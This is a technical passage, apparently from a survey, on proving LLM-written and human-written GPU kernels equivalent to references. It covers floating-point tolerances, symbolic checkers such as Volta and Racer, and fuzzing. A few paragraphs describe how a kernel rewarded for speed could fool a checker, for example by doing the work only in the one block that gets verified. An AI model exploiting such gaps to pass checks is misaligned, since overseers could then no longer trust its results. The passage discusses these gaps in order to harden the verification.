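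KLEE-CL treats floating-point operations as uninterpreted functions, so it assumes only that the same operation on the same inputs gives the same result. The rationale is that two programs usually produce identical floats only if they perform the same operations. KLEE-CL executes both programs symbolically, simplifies the resulting expressions with rewrite rules, and compares them piece by piece. It proved equivalence in 41 of 58 OpenCV comparisons, for images of at most 16 × 16 pixels, and found mismatches in ten.

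One mismatch was in a routine that rounds a float to an unsigned 16-bit integer. The vector version subtracts 32,768, rounds, and adds 32,768 back. For an input just above 0.5, the correct result is 1, but the vector version returns 0. The subtraction loses the excess over 0.5 and leaves −32,767.5, which rounds to −32,768.

Other mismatches were harmless. KLEE-CL found that two versions of a routine took minimums in different orders, which matters only if an input is NaN. An OpenCV developer said that this routine never receives NaN, so Collingbourne and colleagues added an option to assume that no result is NaN. Three more options let the tool ignore the sign of zero, assume that all results are finite, or treat addition and multiplication as associative.

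The last option lets KLEE-CL match the serial and parallel sums, but it is not enough for every harmless change. In another OpenCV routine, both versions compute 8a + 4b:

```
Ordinary version    ((a + a) + (a + a)) + 4 * (b + a)
Vector version      ((6 * a + 4 * b) + a) + a
```

Matching these also requires the rule that 4(b + a) = 4b + 4a, and a checker for softmax needs rules about exponentials. Each added rule lets the checker accept more rounding differences, and a checker that allows all of ordinary algebra effectively works with real numbers.

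A proof about source code can also fail to describe the arithmetic on the chip. KLEE-CL reported a mismatch between the CPU and GPU versions of a physics library because OpenCL allows 32-bit division to be slightly inaccurate. Collingbourne and colleagues changed the division to 64 bits, and the tool then proved the two versions equal. The results still differed on a real GPU because NVIDIA's compiler had wrongly turned the division back to 32 bits. NVIDIA confirmed the bug and fixed it.

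### Why worst-case error bounds are too loose

A checker could instead try to prove that the two results never differ by more than a certain amount. Rounding changes the result of a 32-bit addition by at most about one part in 2^24. If a kernel adds n numbers one after another, its total error is therefore at most about

```
(n - 1) * 2^-24 * (|x1| + |x2| + ... + |xn|)
```

For 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1, this bound is about 1. Two correct kernels could err by that much in opposite directions, so the checker would have to accept a difference of 2. But leaving out one of the numbers changes the sum by at most 1, so the checker would miss that mistake. The bound is more than 10,000 times the typical rounding error, which is below 0.0001 for random numbers in this range.

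Adding in pairs reduces the bound to about 0.003, because each number then goes through only 12 additions. This doesn't help if the reference adds its numbers one after another, since the reference's bound is still about 1. The bound also grows with the magnitude of the inputs, and a 32-bit float can be as large as 3.4 × 10^38.

Some inputs do produce large errors, so large error bounds are not due only to pessimistic formulas. Suppose the inputs are 2^24, then 4,000 ones, then −2^24. Adding from left to right gives 0, because rounding discards each 1 as it is added to 2^24. Adding the ones together first gives the correct answer, 4,000. A valid bound must cover such inputs even if they never occur in practice. Driscoll and colleagues mention several tools that calculate worst-case errors, but conclude that the bounds for reordered tensor sums are too large to be useful.

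### What the real-number model accepts

The GPU checkers by Driscoll and colleagues, Biberstein and colleagues, and Vu and Tan all treat floats as exact real numbers. Programmers and specialized compilers usually do the same when they optimize kernels, and GCC's `-ffast-math` option permits similar optimizations. Over the reals, a sum has the same value in any order, so the checker needs no tolerance for rounding differences. If two kernels give different expressions, they usually compute different functions.

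The table compares this model with the two stricter definitions, assuming no extra rewrite rules for uninterpreted operations:

| Pair of 32-bit computations | Same bits for every input? | Provable with uninterpreted operations? | Equal over the reals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x / 2 and 0.5 · x | Yes | No | Yes |
| (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) | No | No | Yes |
| Softmax with and without subtracting the maximum | No | No | Yes |
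| x / 3 and x · c, where c is the float nearest to 1/3 | No | No | No |

In the last row, the real-number model rejects a harmless change. The float nearest to 1/3 is 11,184,811 / 33,554,432, which is slightly larger than 1/3. Volta, the checker by Driscoll and colleagues, stores constants as exact fractions, so it would treat the two computations as different functions. This can happen whenever a programmer or compiler replaces an exact value with a rounded constant.

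The opposite error is more serious, and softmax shows how it arises. Dividing both the numerator and the denominator by e^m does not change a fraction, so for any number m:

```
e^(x_i - m) / sum of all e^(x_j - m)  =  e^(x_i) / sum of all e^(x_j)
```

Careful implementations choose the largest input as m. No exponent is then above 0, so no exponential is above 1. The plain version, like the example kernel at the start, skips this step. The two versions are the same function over the reals, but they behave very differently in 32-bit floats:

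| Two inputs | Plain version | Maximum subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 88.5 and 88.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 89 and 89 | NaN and NaN | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| −110 and −110 | NaN and NaN | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The exponential of 89 is about 4.5 × 10^38, which is above the largest 32-bit float, so it becomes infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. At 88.5 each exponential still fits but their sum does not, so the kernel divides a finite number by infinity and returns 0, a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary one. At −110 the exponentials round to 0, and 0/0 is NaN.

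Volta can prove the two versions equal with a decision procedure for exponentials. This is useful when the reference is the plain version and the candidate subtracts the maximum, as the fast attention kernel FlashAttention does. But equality is symmetric, so Volta would also accept a plain candidate when the reference subtracts the maximum. Finding the maximum takes time, so rewarding a model for speed would favor candidates that skip this step.

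The real-number model can also hide a loss of precision. Volta assumes that converting between number widths leaves the value unchanged. The usual 16-bit float format has only 11 significant bits, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones in this format, one at a time, returns 2,048, while a reference that keeps its sum in 32 bits returns 4,096. Over the reals, both programs compute the same sum. The OpenCV rounding error also disappears over the reals, because subtracting 32,768 is then exact.

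Biberstein and colleagues explicitly exclude precision errors from what their checker, Dirigo, looks for. They note that this avoids rejecting correct kernels that round differently, but also prevents the tool from checking numerical stability. An "equivalent" verdict from any of these checkers therefore applies only to the formulas being compared, and can be correct even if the candidate returns NaN on inputs that the reference handles well.

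### One tolerance for two kinds of error

Numerical tests run the real arithmetic, so they can detect overflow and lost precision on the inputs they try. Their difficulty is choosing a tolerance that allows for rounding but still catches mistakes. PyTorch's standard comparison accepts a candidate's output x for a reference output y if

```
|x - y|  <=  absolute tolerance + relative tolerance * |y|
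```

An absolute tolerance alone can be too loose for some kernels and too strict for others. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01. If a softmax kernel receives 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, every correct output is below 0.003, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. In a matrix product with outputs near 100,000, neighboring 32-bit floats are about 0.008 apart, so two correct kernels whose results differ by two floating-point steps, or about 0.016, would fail the check.

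The relative part of the tolerance scales with the size of the output, but it helps little when large terms cancel. The correct result may then be close to zero, while the rounding error still depends on the size of the canceled terms. A tolerance wide enough for such cases can hide a wrong formula elsewhere, as Vu and Tan found with six bugs in published libraries.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the tolerance. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of a kernel that omits the step that clips values to a range, but appears correct because the test inputs rarely fall outside that range. Similarly, a test that draws inputs from a standard normal distribution will almost never include a value as large as 89, so it won't reveal the overflow in plain softmax.

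### Better references and more varied shapes

A more precise reference makes the tolerance easier to choose. If the reference and the candidate both use 32-bit floats, a difference may come from rounding in either. A 64-bit float has 53 significant bits, so each rounding error is about 500 million times smaller. The tolerance then has to allow for little more than the candidate's error. A 64-bit reference also has a much larger range. On the inputs 89 and 89, plain softmax returns 0.5 in 64 bits, so the comparison would reveal the candidate's NaN.

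*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) combines such a reference with fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied test inputs. Sarkar criticizes the usual tests because they check each kernel with only one tensor shape, one number type and a tolerance often 10 to 1,000 times larger than the kernel's measured error. KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks for language models, draws five random inputs, all of the same shape.

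Sarkar's method works as follows:

1. A description of each operation states which tensor dimensions must match. In a matrix product, for example, the number of columns in the first matrix must equal the number of rows in the second.
2. The fuzzer chooses a size for each dimension from a list that deliberately mixes regular values, such as 256, with awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025.
3. A reference program computes the result on the CPU in 64 bits, then rounds it to the number type under test.
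4. The test compares the outputs with an absolute tolerance fixed in advance for each operation and number type. It also looks for NaN and infinity.

Sarkar applied this to 24 small kernels, 15 of them correct and nine with a deliberate mistake of a kind that language models make. With 30 tests for each kernel and number type, the method caught every faulty kernel and passed every correct one. After Sarkar added a correct and a faulty attention kernel, the verdicts were the same on five types of NVIDIA GPU.

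One of the faulty kernels has a mistake that affects only some input shapes. The kernel, a softmax written in Triton, processes each row in a block whose length is a power of two, and it must fill any unused positions. It should fill them with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but it uses 0, whose exponential is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, it returns 1/4 for each element instead of 1/3. A row of 256 elements fills its block, so the mistake has no effect. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with mixed shapes. In a separate comparison, it failed none of ten tests with regular shapes and six of ten with awkward ones.

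The results are less convincing as evidence that ordinary tests miss all nine mistakes. In one faulty kernel, GELU lacks its factor of 0.5, so every output is twice what it should be. Sarkar reports that this kernel passes the fixed-shape test because the tolerance was larger than the error. But for an input of 1, the kernel returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error far above KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01. Sarkar also chose the mistakes rather than taking them from the output of real models, so the study can't show how often such models make them.

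Nor do varied shapes help with mistakes that only rare values reveal, such as the hardshrink bug, which needs an input of exactly 0.5.

### What a proof and a test each leave open

A real-number proof shows that two kernels compute the same mathematical function for every input and every order of addition that the proof covers. It doesn't show whether the candidate's floating-point results are accurate, or even finite. Plain softmax, for example, passes the proof but fails a test that includes large inputs. A numerical test measures the candidate's accuracy, but only on the inputs and chip tested. The half-summed column passes the usual test even though it fails the proof.

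Using both a proof and a test makes each one's task easier. Once the proof has ruled out wrong formulas, the test's tolerance doesn't have to be tight enough to catch them and can allow generously for rounding. The test can then concentrate on cases the proof ignores, such as very large and very small inputs, long sums with cancellation, and kernels that store intermediate results in 16 bits. A 64-bit reference is well suited to this because it can show whether a difference comes from the candidate or from rounding in the original 32-bit reference.

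A solver can also help choose test inputs. Biberstein and colleagues point out that Dirigo can query the solver for a counterexample in which the two results differ by more than a given tolerance. If a formula is wrong, this can produce an input that reveals the mistake in an ordinary GPU run. The solver cannot find inputs on which the results differ only through rounding or overflow, because those results are equal over the reals. After a successful proof, finding those inputs still depends on sampling or on a person who knows where the arithmetic is fragile.

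## Proving two fixed-shape GPU kernels equal

In the real-number model, two kernels are equivalent if the formula for each output of one equals the formula for the matching output of the other. To prove equivalence, a checker has to derive these formulas from many interacting threads and then decide whether they are equal. Volta, the checker by Driscoll and colleagues, does both automatically for fixed-shape kernels, whose tensor sizes, branches and memory addresses do not depend on the data.

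### Which kernels have a fixed shape

Volta takes the PTX code of both kernels, the number of blocks and threads, and the location and size of each tensor. Together with a thread's number, this information must determine every branch the thread takes and every address it accesses. In the softmax kernel introduced at the start, with n = 128, each thread's loop then becomes 128 consecutive additions. Every thread runs a plain list of instructions, so Volta doesn't have to find a relation between two loops, but its proof holds only for the given sizes.

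Branches may still depend on thread numbers and loop counters. In attention with a causal mask, for example, each token may use only itself and earlier tokens, so a fast kernel skips the part of the attention score table above the diagonal. Whether a position lies above the diagonal depends only on its row and column, so Volta can follow the branch. Kernels may also take a maximum, because Volta treats it as a single operation even though the result depends on the data.

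Driscoll and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that many kernels fit:

- Liew and colleagues, who built the race checker FaialAA, found memory accesses that were independent of both control flow and data in 59.5% of 2,770 GPU programs.
- Leung and colleagues (2012) found that in 52 of 76 programs from NVIDIA's CUDA development kit, threads access the same memory locations on every input.
- Sharma, Bauer and Aiken (2015) built a race detector called Weft that makes all of Volta's assumptions, and all 26 scientific computations they studied satisfied them.

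Only the Weft study tested all the conditions, and its sample was small. The evidence for machine learning is more direct. The JAX framework permits only tensors with fixed dimensions, and Biberstein and colleagues report that in every task in the first three levels of KernelBench, the branches, addresses and shapes do not depend on the data.

Volta stops with an error when a branch or an address depends on an unknown value. It therefore cannot check sorting kernels or top-k kernels, which pick the k largest of many numbers, because they compare elements and swap them depending on the result. Language models use such kernels to choose which of their specialized subnetworks should process a token. Volta also cannot check kernels that look up addresses in a table, as paged caches require, if the table is part of the input data.

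### Running every thread on symbols

Volta runs each thread in turn, starting with thread 0, on variables instead of numbers until the thread reaches a barrier or exits. Once all the threads that a barrier is waiting for have arrived or exited, the threads at the barrier continue, and Volta runs them in turn again. Each memory location holds a formula over the inputs. Shared memory needs no special treatment because a thread that reads a location gets the formula that another thread stored there, which GPUVerify's two-thread method could not provide.

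GPUVerify clears its log of memory accesses at each barrier. That works if every barrier covers the whole block, but fast kernels also use barriers that cover only one warp or part of one. Instructions for tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small matrices, synchronize a warp in the same way. Volta therefore records for each location which thread wrote it last, and which threads have not met the writer at a barrier since. It keeps a similar set for every thread that has read the location. Two rules then detect races:

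- A thread may read a location if it wrote the current value itself or has met the last writer at a barrier since the write.
- A thread may write to a location under the same condition, provided that it has also met every other thread that read the location, at a barrier after that thread's last read.

If thread 0 writes to a location and its warp then meets at a warp barrier, thread 5 may read the location. Thread 40 belongs to the next warp, so it has to wait for a barrier that covers the whole block. If the softmax kernel lacked its barrier, thread 0 would read `e[1]` before thread 1 wrote to it, and Volta would report a race at that write.

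Driscoll and colleagues prove that these rules catch every race within a block. They also state that every reported race is real, but the rules can report false races because they count only direct synchronization between two threads. Suppose thread 0 writes a value and synchronizes with thread 5 at one barrier, and thread 5 then synchronizes with thread 6 at another. Thread 6 can safely read the value, but the rules report a race. This can happen only when barriers cover overlapping parts of a warp, and it makes Volta reject a correct kernel rather than accept a wrong one.

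Barriers for parts of a warp can also cause deadlock. If thread 0 waits for threads 0 and 1 while thread 1 waits for the whole warp, neither can continue. Volta reports a deadlock when every remaining thread is waiting and no barrier can open.

FaialAA's false alarms typically involve addresses that a kernel reads from an array. Volta also avoids these, as long as the array's contents do not depend on the input. Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on five kernels from the libraries OpenMM and Megatron-LM in which developers had fixed a race. Volta found the race in each old version and no races in the new ones.

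### Why one schedule is enough

Volta examines one order of execution, but its result must hold for every order. The proof that it does relies on confluence, which means that if two schedules lead from the same state to different states, execution can continue from each of those to a common state. A finished run has no further steps, so any two finished runs that start from the same state must end in the same state.

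The proof starts with single steps. If thread 0 writes to `e[0]` and thread 1 writes to `e[1]`, the memory ends up the same in either order. If both write to `e[0]`, the order matters, but Volta reports a race whichever thread goes first. Driscoll and colleagues show that, for every pair of possible steps, the two resulting states can lead to the same later state. They then combine these cases to cover schedules of any length. They checked the proof, which has many cases, with the proof assistant Agda.

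Therefore, if Volta's run finishes without an error, every schedule finishes with the same formulas, and if its run deadlocks, every schedule deadlocks. For a kernel that contains both a race and a possible deadlock, Volta may report either error, but it always reports the same one.

In a fixed-shape kernel, neither the schedule nor the input can change which barriers a thread reaches or which addresses it accesses, so a single run on symbolic inputs shows whether the kernel has a race on any input. A single run would not be enough if a thread could branch on a value in memory, because the schedule might then change which barriers the thread reaches.

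Driscoll and colleagues combine these results to prove a soundness theorem. If both kernels run on symbolic inputs without an error and their output formulas are equal, then they produce the same outputs for all real-valued inputs and all schedules. The Agda proof covers confluence, but not the program that implements the method.

### Two formulas for softmax

Driscoll and colleagues illustrate the method with a softmax of four numbers, x0 to x3. The reference is the plain version, which adds up the four exponentials. The candidate is the "online" version that FlashAttention uses:

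```
m = -infinity                  // largest input so far
d = 0                          // scaled sum so far
for each input v:
    new_m = max(m, v)
    d = d * exp(m - new_m) + exp(v - new_m)
    m = new_m
output i = exp(x_i - m) / d
```

The candidate finds the maximum and the sum in a single pass. It divides every exponential by e^m, where m is the largest input so far. When a larger input arrives, it multiplies the old sum by exp(m - new_m) to adjust it to the new maximum. This lets the kernel process a long row piece by piece without storing all the exponentials.

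Volta derives these outputs, where i is 0, 1, 2 or 3:

```
Reference    e^(x_i) / D
             D = ((e^x0 + e^x1) + e^x2) + e^x3

Candidate    e^(x_i - M3) / E
             E = ((e^(x0-M1) + e^(x1-M1)) * e^(M1-M2) + e^(x2-M2)) * e^(M2-M3)
                 + e^(x3-M3)
             M1 = max(x0, x1),  M2 = max(M1, x2),  M3 = max(M2, x3)
```

The formulas look different, but multiplying out E removes M1 and M2. For example, e^(x0-M1) · e^(M1-M2) is e^(x0-M2), and multiplying this by e^(M2-M3) gives e^(x0-M3). All four terms end up with the same factor:

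```
E = e^(x0-M3) + e^(x1-M3) + e^(x2-M3) + e^(x3-M3) = e^(-M3) * D
```

The candidate's numerator is also e^(-M3) times the reference's, so the factor cancels and the outputs are equal. This calculation holds for any real numbers M1, M2 and M3, even if they are not maxima, so Volta does not need to determine which input is the largest.

Volta does such calculations by rewriting each output as a fraction in a standard form. It multiplies out all products, combines terms with the same exponent, and sorts the rest. To compare two fractions, it first tests whether they differ only by a common factor in the numerator and denominator, as they do here. If not, it multiplies each numerator by the other fraction's denominator and checks whether the difference between the two products is zero.

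### When a sum of exponentials is zero

If all terms cancel, the two formulas are equal. Completeness also requires that the formulas differ for some input whenever terms remain. This needs proof, because it does not hold for all kinds of functions. For example, sin²(x) + cos²(x) − 1 is always zero although no two terms cancel.

Driscoll and colleagues prove that exponentials allow no such surprises. Let p1 to pm and h1 to hm be polynomials, and suppose that for every x

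```
p1(x) * e^h1(x) + p2(x) * e^h2(x) + ... + pm(x) * e^hm(x) = 0
```

Suppose the sum p1 · e^h1 + … + pm · e^hm is always zero. If the exponents h1 to hm are all different and have no constant term, then every coefficient p1 to pm must be the zero polynomial. Constant terms must be excluded because e · e^x − e^(x+1) is always zero, although x and x + 1 are different exponents. Rewriting e^(x+1) as e · e^x gives both terms the same exponent, and they cancel.

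The proof for a single variable uses induction on the number of terms. If there is only one term, p1 must be zero everywhere because an exponential is never zero. If there are more, let hm be the exponent that eventually grows faster than all the others as x increases, and divide the equation by e^hm:

```
p1 * e^(h1-hm) + ... + p(m-1) * e^(h(m-1)-hm) + pm = 0
```

Each difference in the exponents now tends to minus infinity. The exponentials therefore shrink faster than any polynomial can grow, so every term except pm tends to 0. Since the whole sum is 0, pm must also tend to 0. Only the zero polynomial does this, because a nonzero constant does not change and a nonconstant polynomial grows without limit. So pm is zero, which leaves an equation with one fewer term.

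The proof handles several variables by replacing each with a random multiple of a single variable y. Different exponents almost surely stay different, and a nonzero coefficient almost surely stays nonzero, so the one-variable result applies.

The theorem covers only some of the formulas that Volta accepts. It requires exponents to be polynomials, which excludes a softmax applied to the result of another softmax. The proof also leaves out maxima and minima. One could handle them by considering each possible order of the inputs, but Volta instead simplifies the patterns that occur in the tested kernels. For formulas outside the theorem, Volta may fail to prove that two equal formulas are equal.

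### What Volta has proved

The team tested kernels written by people, language models and a compiler. The times below include symbolic execution and formula comparison, on a single processor core.

| Candidates | Work done by one block | Result | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six later versions of a sum from an NVIDIA tutorial | 128 numbers, up to 128 threads | Three proved, three rejected for races | About 3 milliseconds or less |
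| Six optimized matrix multiplications from a tutorial | A 64 × 64 tile of a 4,096 × 4,096 result, 128 to 512 threads | All proved | 121 to 129 seconds |
| Three FlashAttention kernels | 16 queries, 512 keys and 512 values of 64 numbers each, 128 threads | All proved | 158 to 163 seconds |
| A convolution written by a language model | A 128 × 128 tile, 256 threads | Proved | 46 seconds |
| Three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code | A 32 × 32 tile of a 4,096 × 4,096 result, 512 threads | All proved | 42 to 53 seconds |
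| Matrix multiplications from the compiler TileLang, with three tile sizes | Up to a 64 × 64 tile, 128 threads | All proved | 4 to 79 seconds |

The three rejected sums rely on warps running in lockstep. The tutorial's matrix multiplications run at 1% to 95% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library, so the method can handle aggressive optimization. Each output in these tests is a sum of 4,096 products, and each tile has 4,096 outputs, so a kernel performs about 17 million multiplications per tile.

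For FlashAttention, the reference runs in a single thread. The three candidates use 128 threads and the online softmax, and two of them also use tensor cores. Volta compares only the final formulas, so it doesn't need a mapping between the reference's steps and the candidate's.

The convolution kernel is closest to the code a speed reward would have to evaluate. A language model optimized it over 13 rounds and made it about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. The kernel performs the convolution as a matrix multiplication on tensor cores, calculates some values in advance and overlaps several stages of the work. While verifying it, the team found that reading past the end of an array in shared memory may go unnoticed. On three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, 64 threads could read an array of 48 elements without a crash. The extra threads received zeros, and NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer could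 miss the error. Volta reports the error, which matters because future GPUs may behave differently.

These results are stronger evidence that Volta can verify correct kernels than that it can catch incorrect ones. It found races and out-of-bounds reads, but no wrong formulas. Vu and Tan report that Volta detects only 9 of the 82 bugs their own checker found in published libraries.

### Comparison with Z3

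The team also tested whether the solver Z3 could replace Volta's own procedure for comparing formulas. They gave Z3 the formulas for a single output of each kernel.

| Formulas | Z3 | Volta, first output | Volta, typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial matrix multiplications | Proved in 45 to 50 milliseconds | 358 to 435 milliseconds | 17 to 18 milliseconds |
| FlashAttention | "Unknown" after 3 seconds | About 6.4 seconds | About 90 milliseconds |

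Z3 solved all 18 cases that had no exponentials. In cases with exponentials, it succeeded only when the two formulas were already identical after symbolic execution. Adding the identity e^x · e^y = e^(x+y) did not help, as Z3 still returned "unknown" on FlashAttention and took more than five minutes to do so. These tests used Z3 4.8.12, which is several years old, so a newer version might do better.

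Volta is slow on the first output because it analyzes both kernels' formulas as a whole. It stores intermediate results and reuses them for later outputs. In attention, for instance, the 64 outputs of a row share the same softmax denominator, so Volta simplifies it only once.

### One block at a time

Volta compares each block of the reference with the same-numbered block of the candidate. In the tests, it checked only block 0, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. For the matrix multiplications with 64 × 64 tiles, this meant checking one of 4,096 blocks.

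This assumption is dangerous when candidates are rewarded for speed. A candidate that did the full work in block 0 and returned immediately in every other block would be very fast, and Volta would accept it. Volta can also miss an honest mistake, such as a missing bounds check in the last block, whose tile may extend past the edge of the matrix. Checking every block separately would catch both errors. At about two minutes each, 4,096 blocks would take almost six days on one core, though they could be checked in parallel on many. Even then, Volta would not detect a race between two blocks that write to the same place in global memory.

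Comparing matching blocks also rules out candidates that divide the work differently. In split-K matrix multiplication, for example, several blocks each compute part of a long sum and a second launch adds the parts, so no single block of the candidate produces what one block of the reference does. Combining several kernels into one, a common way to avoid slow global memory accesses, causes the same problem.

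Biberstein and colleagues collected 6,988 AI-written programs whose references are written in PyTorch. Volta cannot check these programs because it cannot compare a kernel with a PyTorch operation. The team estimates that even with that ability, Volta could check only about 242 of them, because the others do not replace each PyTorch operation with its own kernel.

Volta also does not support trigonometric functions or square roots of data, which many normalization layers need. It does support the square root of a known number, such as the one in attention's scaling factor. Its model excludes atomic operations and asynchronous synchronization, and its proofs share the limitations of the real-number model. Programs must generally read a value at the width at which it was stored, because half of a real number's bits has no meaning in this model.

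Multiplying out formulas can make them grow exponentially. The product (a1 + b1)(a2 + b2) has four terms, and a product of 30 such factors has more than a billion. Driscoll and colleagues did not encounter this growth, because machine learning kernels rarely multiply many sums together. They give no upper limit on how long a comparison can take.

### Random tests with exact arithmetic

A tool can also test whether formulas are equal without writing them out. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) does this in a superoptimizer for machine learning programs. It generates many candidates and evaluates each one on random inputs, using whole numbers modulo a prime instead of floating point. Arithmetic modulo 227, for example, keeps only the remainder after division by 227. There is no rounding, so the test needs no tolerance.

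Suppose a candidate computes x² + y² where the reference computes (x + y)². The results differ by 2xy, which is zero modulo 227 only if x or y is zero, so a random test misses the mistake less than 1% of the time. More generally, a nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero modulo a prime p at a random point with probability at most d/p.

Li and Wu (2025) explain in *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates* that exponentials require a second prime. The test replaces e with a whole number a, and the rule a^x · a^y = a^(x+y) must still hold. With the prime 7 and a = 2, the rule fails if exponents are also taken modulo 7. For x = y = 4, 2^4 · 2^4 = 256, which leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 7, but the exponent 4 + 4 is reduced to 1, which gives 2^1 = 2. The rule holds if exponents are taken modulo 3, because 2^3 = 8 leaves the remainder 1, so the remainders of the powers of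 2 repeat every three steps. In general, if p is the prime used for everything else, the prime q used for exponents must divide p − 1, and a^q must leave the remainder 1 when divided by p.

Each number in the test therefore has two remainders, one for each prime, except that an exponential has only the remainder modulo p and so cannot be used as an exponent. This limits the test to programs with at most one exponential on any path from input to output. These programs may also contain division and operations such as matrix multiplication, but not a maximum, so the test does not apply to the online softmax above.

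Equivalent programs always pass the test, but unequal programs can pass too. Wu and colleagues show that an unequal pair passes one test with a probability of at most about 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of different exponential terms in the formula for their difference. For k = 50, this bound is 98%, so a single test guarantees little, but about 700 independent tests would reduce the bound to one in a million. Li and Wu propose a conjecture in number theory that, if true, would make a single test reliable with high probability.

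Mirage does not yet provide this guarantee. It runs one test with p = 227 and q = 113, which are small enough to be fast on a GPU. The theorem requires d · k^4 to be less than q, so with q = 113 it covers at most three exponential terms. Wu and colleagues observed no wrong acceptances, and they planned to add a guaranteed check for the best candidate at the end of the search. The lack of wrong acceptances is limited evidence that the test would be reliable in a speed reward, because Mirage does not learn from the candidates that pass.

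Mirage also tests a description of the computation rather than the finished kernel. It chooses memory layouts, inserts barriers and generates CUDA code after the test, so the test would miss an error in any of these steps, whereas Volta could detect a missing barrier because it reads the compiled PTX.

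## Checkers tried on thousands of real kernels

Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on about two dozen kernels they had chosen themselves, so their results cannot show how many ordinary kernels a checker can handle. Two other teams have since tried their checkers on large collections of code they did not write. Racer, the checker by Vu and Tan, ran on 2,408 kernels from production libraries. Dirigo ran on 6,988 programs written by an AI system. Like Volta, both tools read PTX and treat floats as exact real numbers. But Racer compares the whole output, while Dirigo usually compares only a few positions, so a kernel that passes Dirigo may still be wrong at positions it did not compare.

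### Running every block

Volta compares only block 0 of each kernel, while Racer runs every thread of every block symbolically and then compares the output tensors element by element, regardless of which block wrote each element. In one comparison from the FlagGems library, block 0 of the candidate writes four elements that the reference spreads over four blocks. Racer can compare these two kernels, but Volta cannot. Racer also keeps the contents of global memory between launches, so it can handle programs that run several kernels in sequence.

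A known bug in vLLM shows how a comparison works. Rotary embedding encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. The model GPT-J pairs neighboring numbers, so x0 goes with x1 and x2 with x3. For this model, vLLM used a kernel with the pairing of another model, GPT-NeoX, in which x0 goes with x2 and x1 with x3. If c and s are the cosine and sine of the first rotation angle, the formulas for the first output are:

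```
Reference     c * x0 - s * x1
Candidate     c * x0 - s * x2
Difference    s * (x1 - x2)
```

With s = 1, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the difference is 1, so Racer returns "inequivalent" with these values as the counterexample. The two kernels perform the same arithmetic and differ only in the addresses they read.

### One proof for many outputs

For each cell, Racer subtracts one formula from the other and uses SymPy, a computer algebra program, to try to simplify the difference to zero. Doing this separately for thousands of cells would be slow, although the formulas are often nearly identical. A softmax of three numbers is a simple example:

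```
out[0] = e^x0 / (e^x0 + e^x1 + e^x2)
out[1] = e^x1 / (e^x0 + e^x1 + e^x2)
```

Swapping x0 and x1 turns the first formula into the second, apart from the order of the terms in the sum. If the same swap turns the candidate's formula for out[0] into its formula for out[1], a proof for out[0] also covers out[1]. In matrix multiplication, the corresponding step replaces one row and one column of the inputs with another row and column.

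Racer guesses such a renaming from the input elements that each output uses, then checks the guess against both programs' formulas. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot lead to a wrong proof. This is safer than Volta's assumption about blocks, because the formulas of a candidate that did its work only in block 0 would not match the renamed ones.

For one linear-attention kernel with 2,048 output cells, Racer needed 16 separate proofs, and the total time fell from 205 to 17 seconds. Across 40 equivalent kernels, the average fell from 14.5 to 6 seconds. Vu and Tan also made one dimension of each kernel four times as large. At that size, for the 38 equivalent kernels that finished at every size, comparing the formulas took 2.1 seconds on average, but running all the threads symbolically took about 28 seconds. Reusing proofs does not reduce the time spent running the threads.

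### When algebra does not settle the question

SymPy may fail to simplify a difference to zero even when the programs are equal. When this happens, Racer substitutes specific fractions for the inputs and calculates the difference exactly. An exponential or a logarithm usually has no exact value as a fraction, so Racer calculates an interval certain to contain the true value. If the difference is not zero, or if its interval excludes zero, the programs are inequivalent. A result of zero does not prove that they are equivalent, since two different formulas can agree at one point.

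Numbers chosen this way would rarely expose the hardshrink bug, in which the two versions differ only when the input equals the threshold. Racer therefore also passes unsettled cells to Z3, which can search for an input that makes the versions differ. Racer accepts Z3's counterexample only if the exact calculation confirms it. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, Racer settles the cell as equal.

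These extra steps help a great deal in finding bugs. Symbolic execution reported 35 of the study's 82 bugs as races or memory errors. The other 47 involved the output formulas. Algebra alone exposed one of them, exact calculation another 36, and Z3 four more. Racer returned "unknown" for the remaining six, which Vu and Tan found by reading the code.

### What Racer found in production libraries

Vu and Tan collected the kernels from 41 sources and recorded the settings of real launches. They checked each kernel in several configurations, which can give different results. The table counts each kernel once:

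| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug in any | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug in at least one configuration | 197 | 8.2% |
| Racer could not run the kernel | 499 | 20.7% |
| Only timeouts | 14 | 0.6% |

A kernel in the first row may still be wrong in a configuration that nobody checked. The strength of each proof also depends on the reference. Some references were independent implementations, some were simple versions of the operation drafted by a language model, and some were the same kernel with different settings, such as another way of dividing up the work. A proof that two settings agree does not rule out a mistake they share.

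The 197 possible bugs include 77 kernels with a counterexample, 23 with an "unknown" result and 110 with a reported race or memory error. Some kernels appear in more than one group. Vu and Tan reviewed these results by hand and found 82 distinct bugs in 23 libraries. Comparing 82 with 197 does not give a false-alarm rate, because several kernels can share a bug and the study leaves out new findings that the team did not report to the libraries' developers.

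Six of the 82 bugs were already known. Of the 76 new ones, 41 have outside confirmation. Developers fixed 29 and acknowledged four, and independent contributors validated eight. The confirmation rate varies widely between libraries. All 11 bugs in flash-linear-attention were confirmed, but only five of the 23 new ones in FlagGems were.

Racer stops without a verdict when a kernel uses unsupported integer operations or forms of synchronization, or when an address or a branch depends on the input data. It also limits how long a symbolic execution may run. A speed reward based on Racer would therefore need another rule for about a fifth of such kernels.

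### How bugs get past tests

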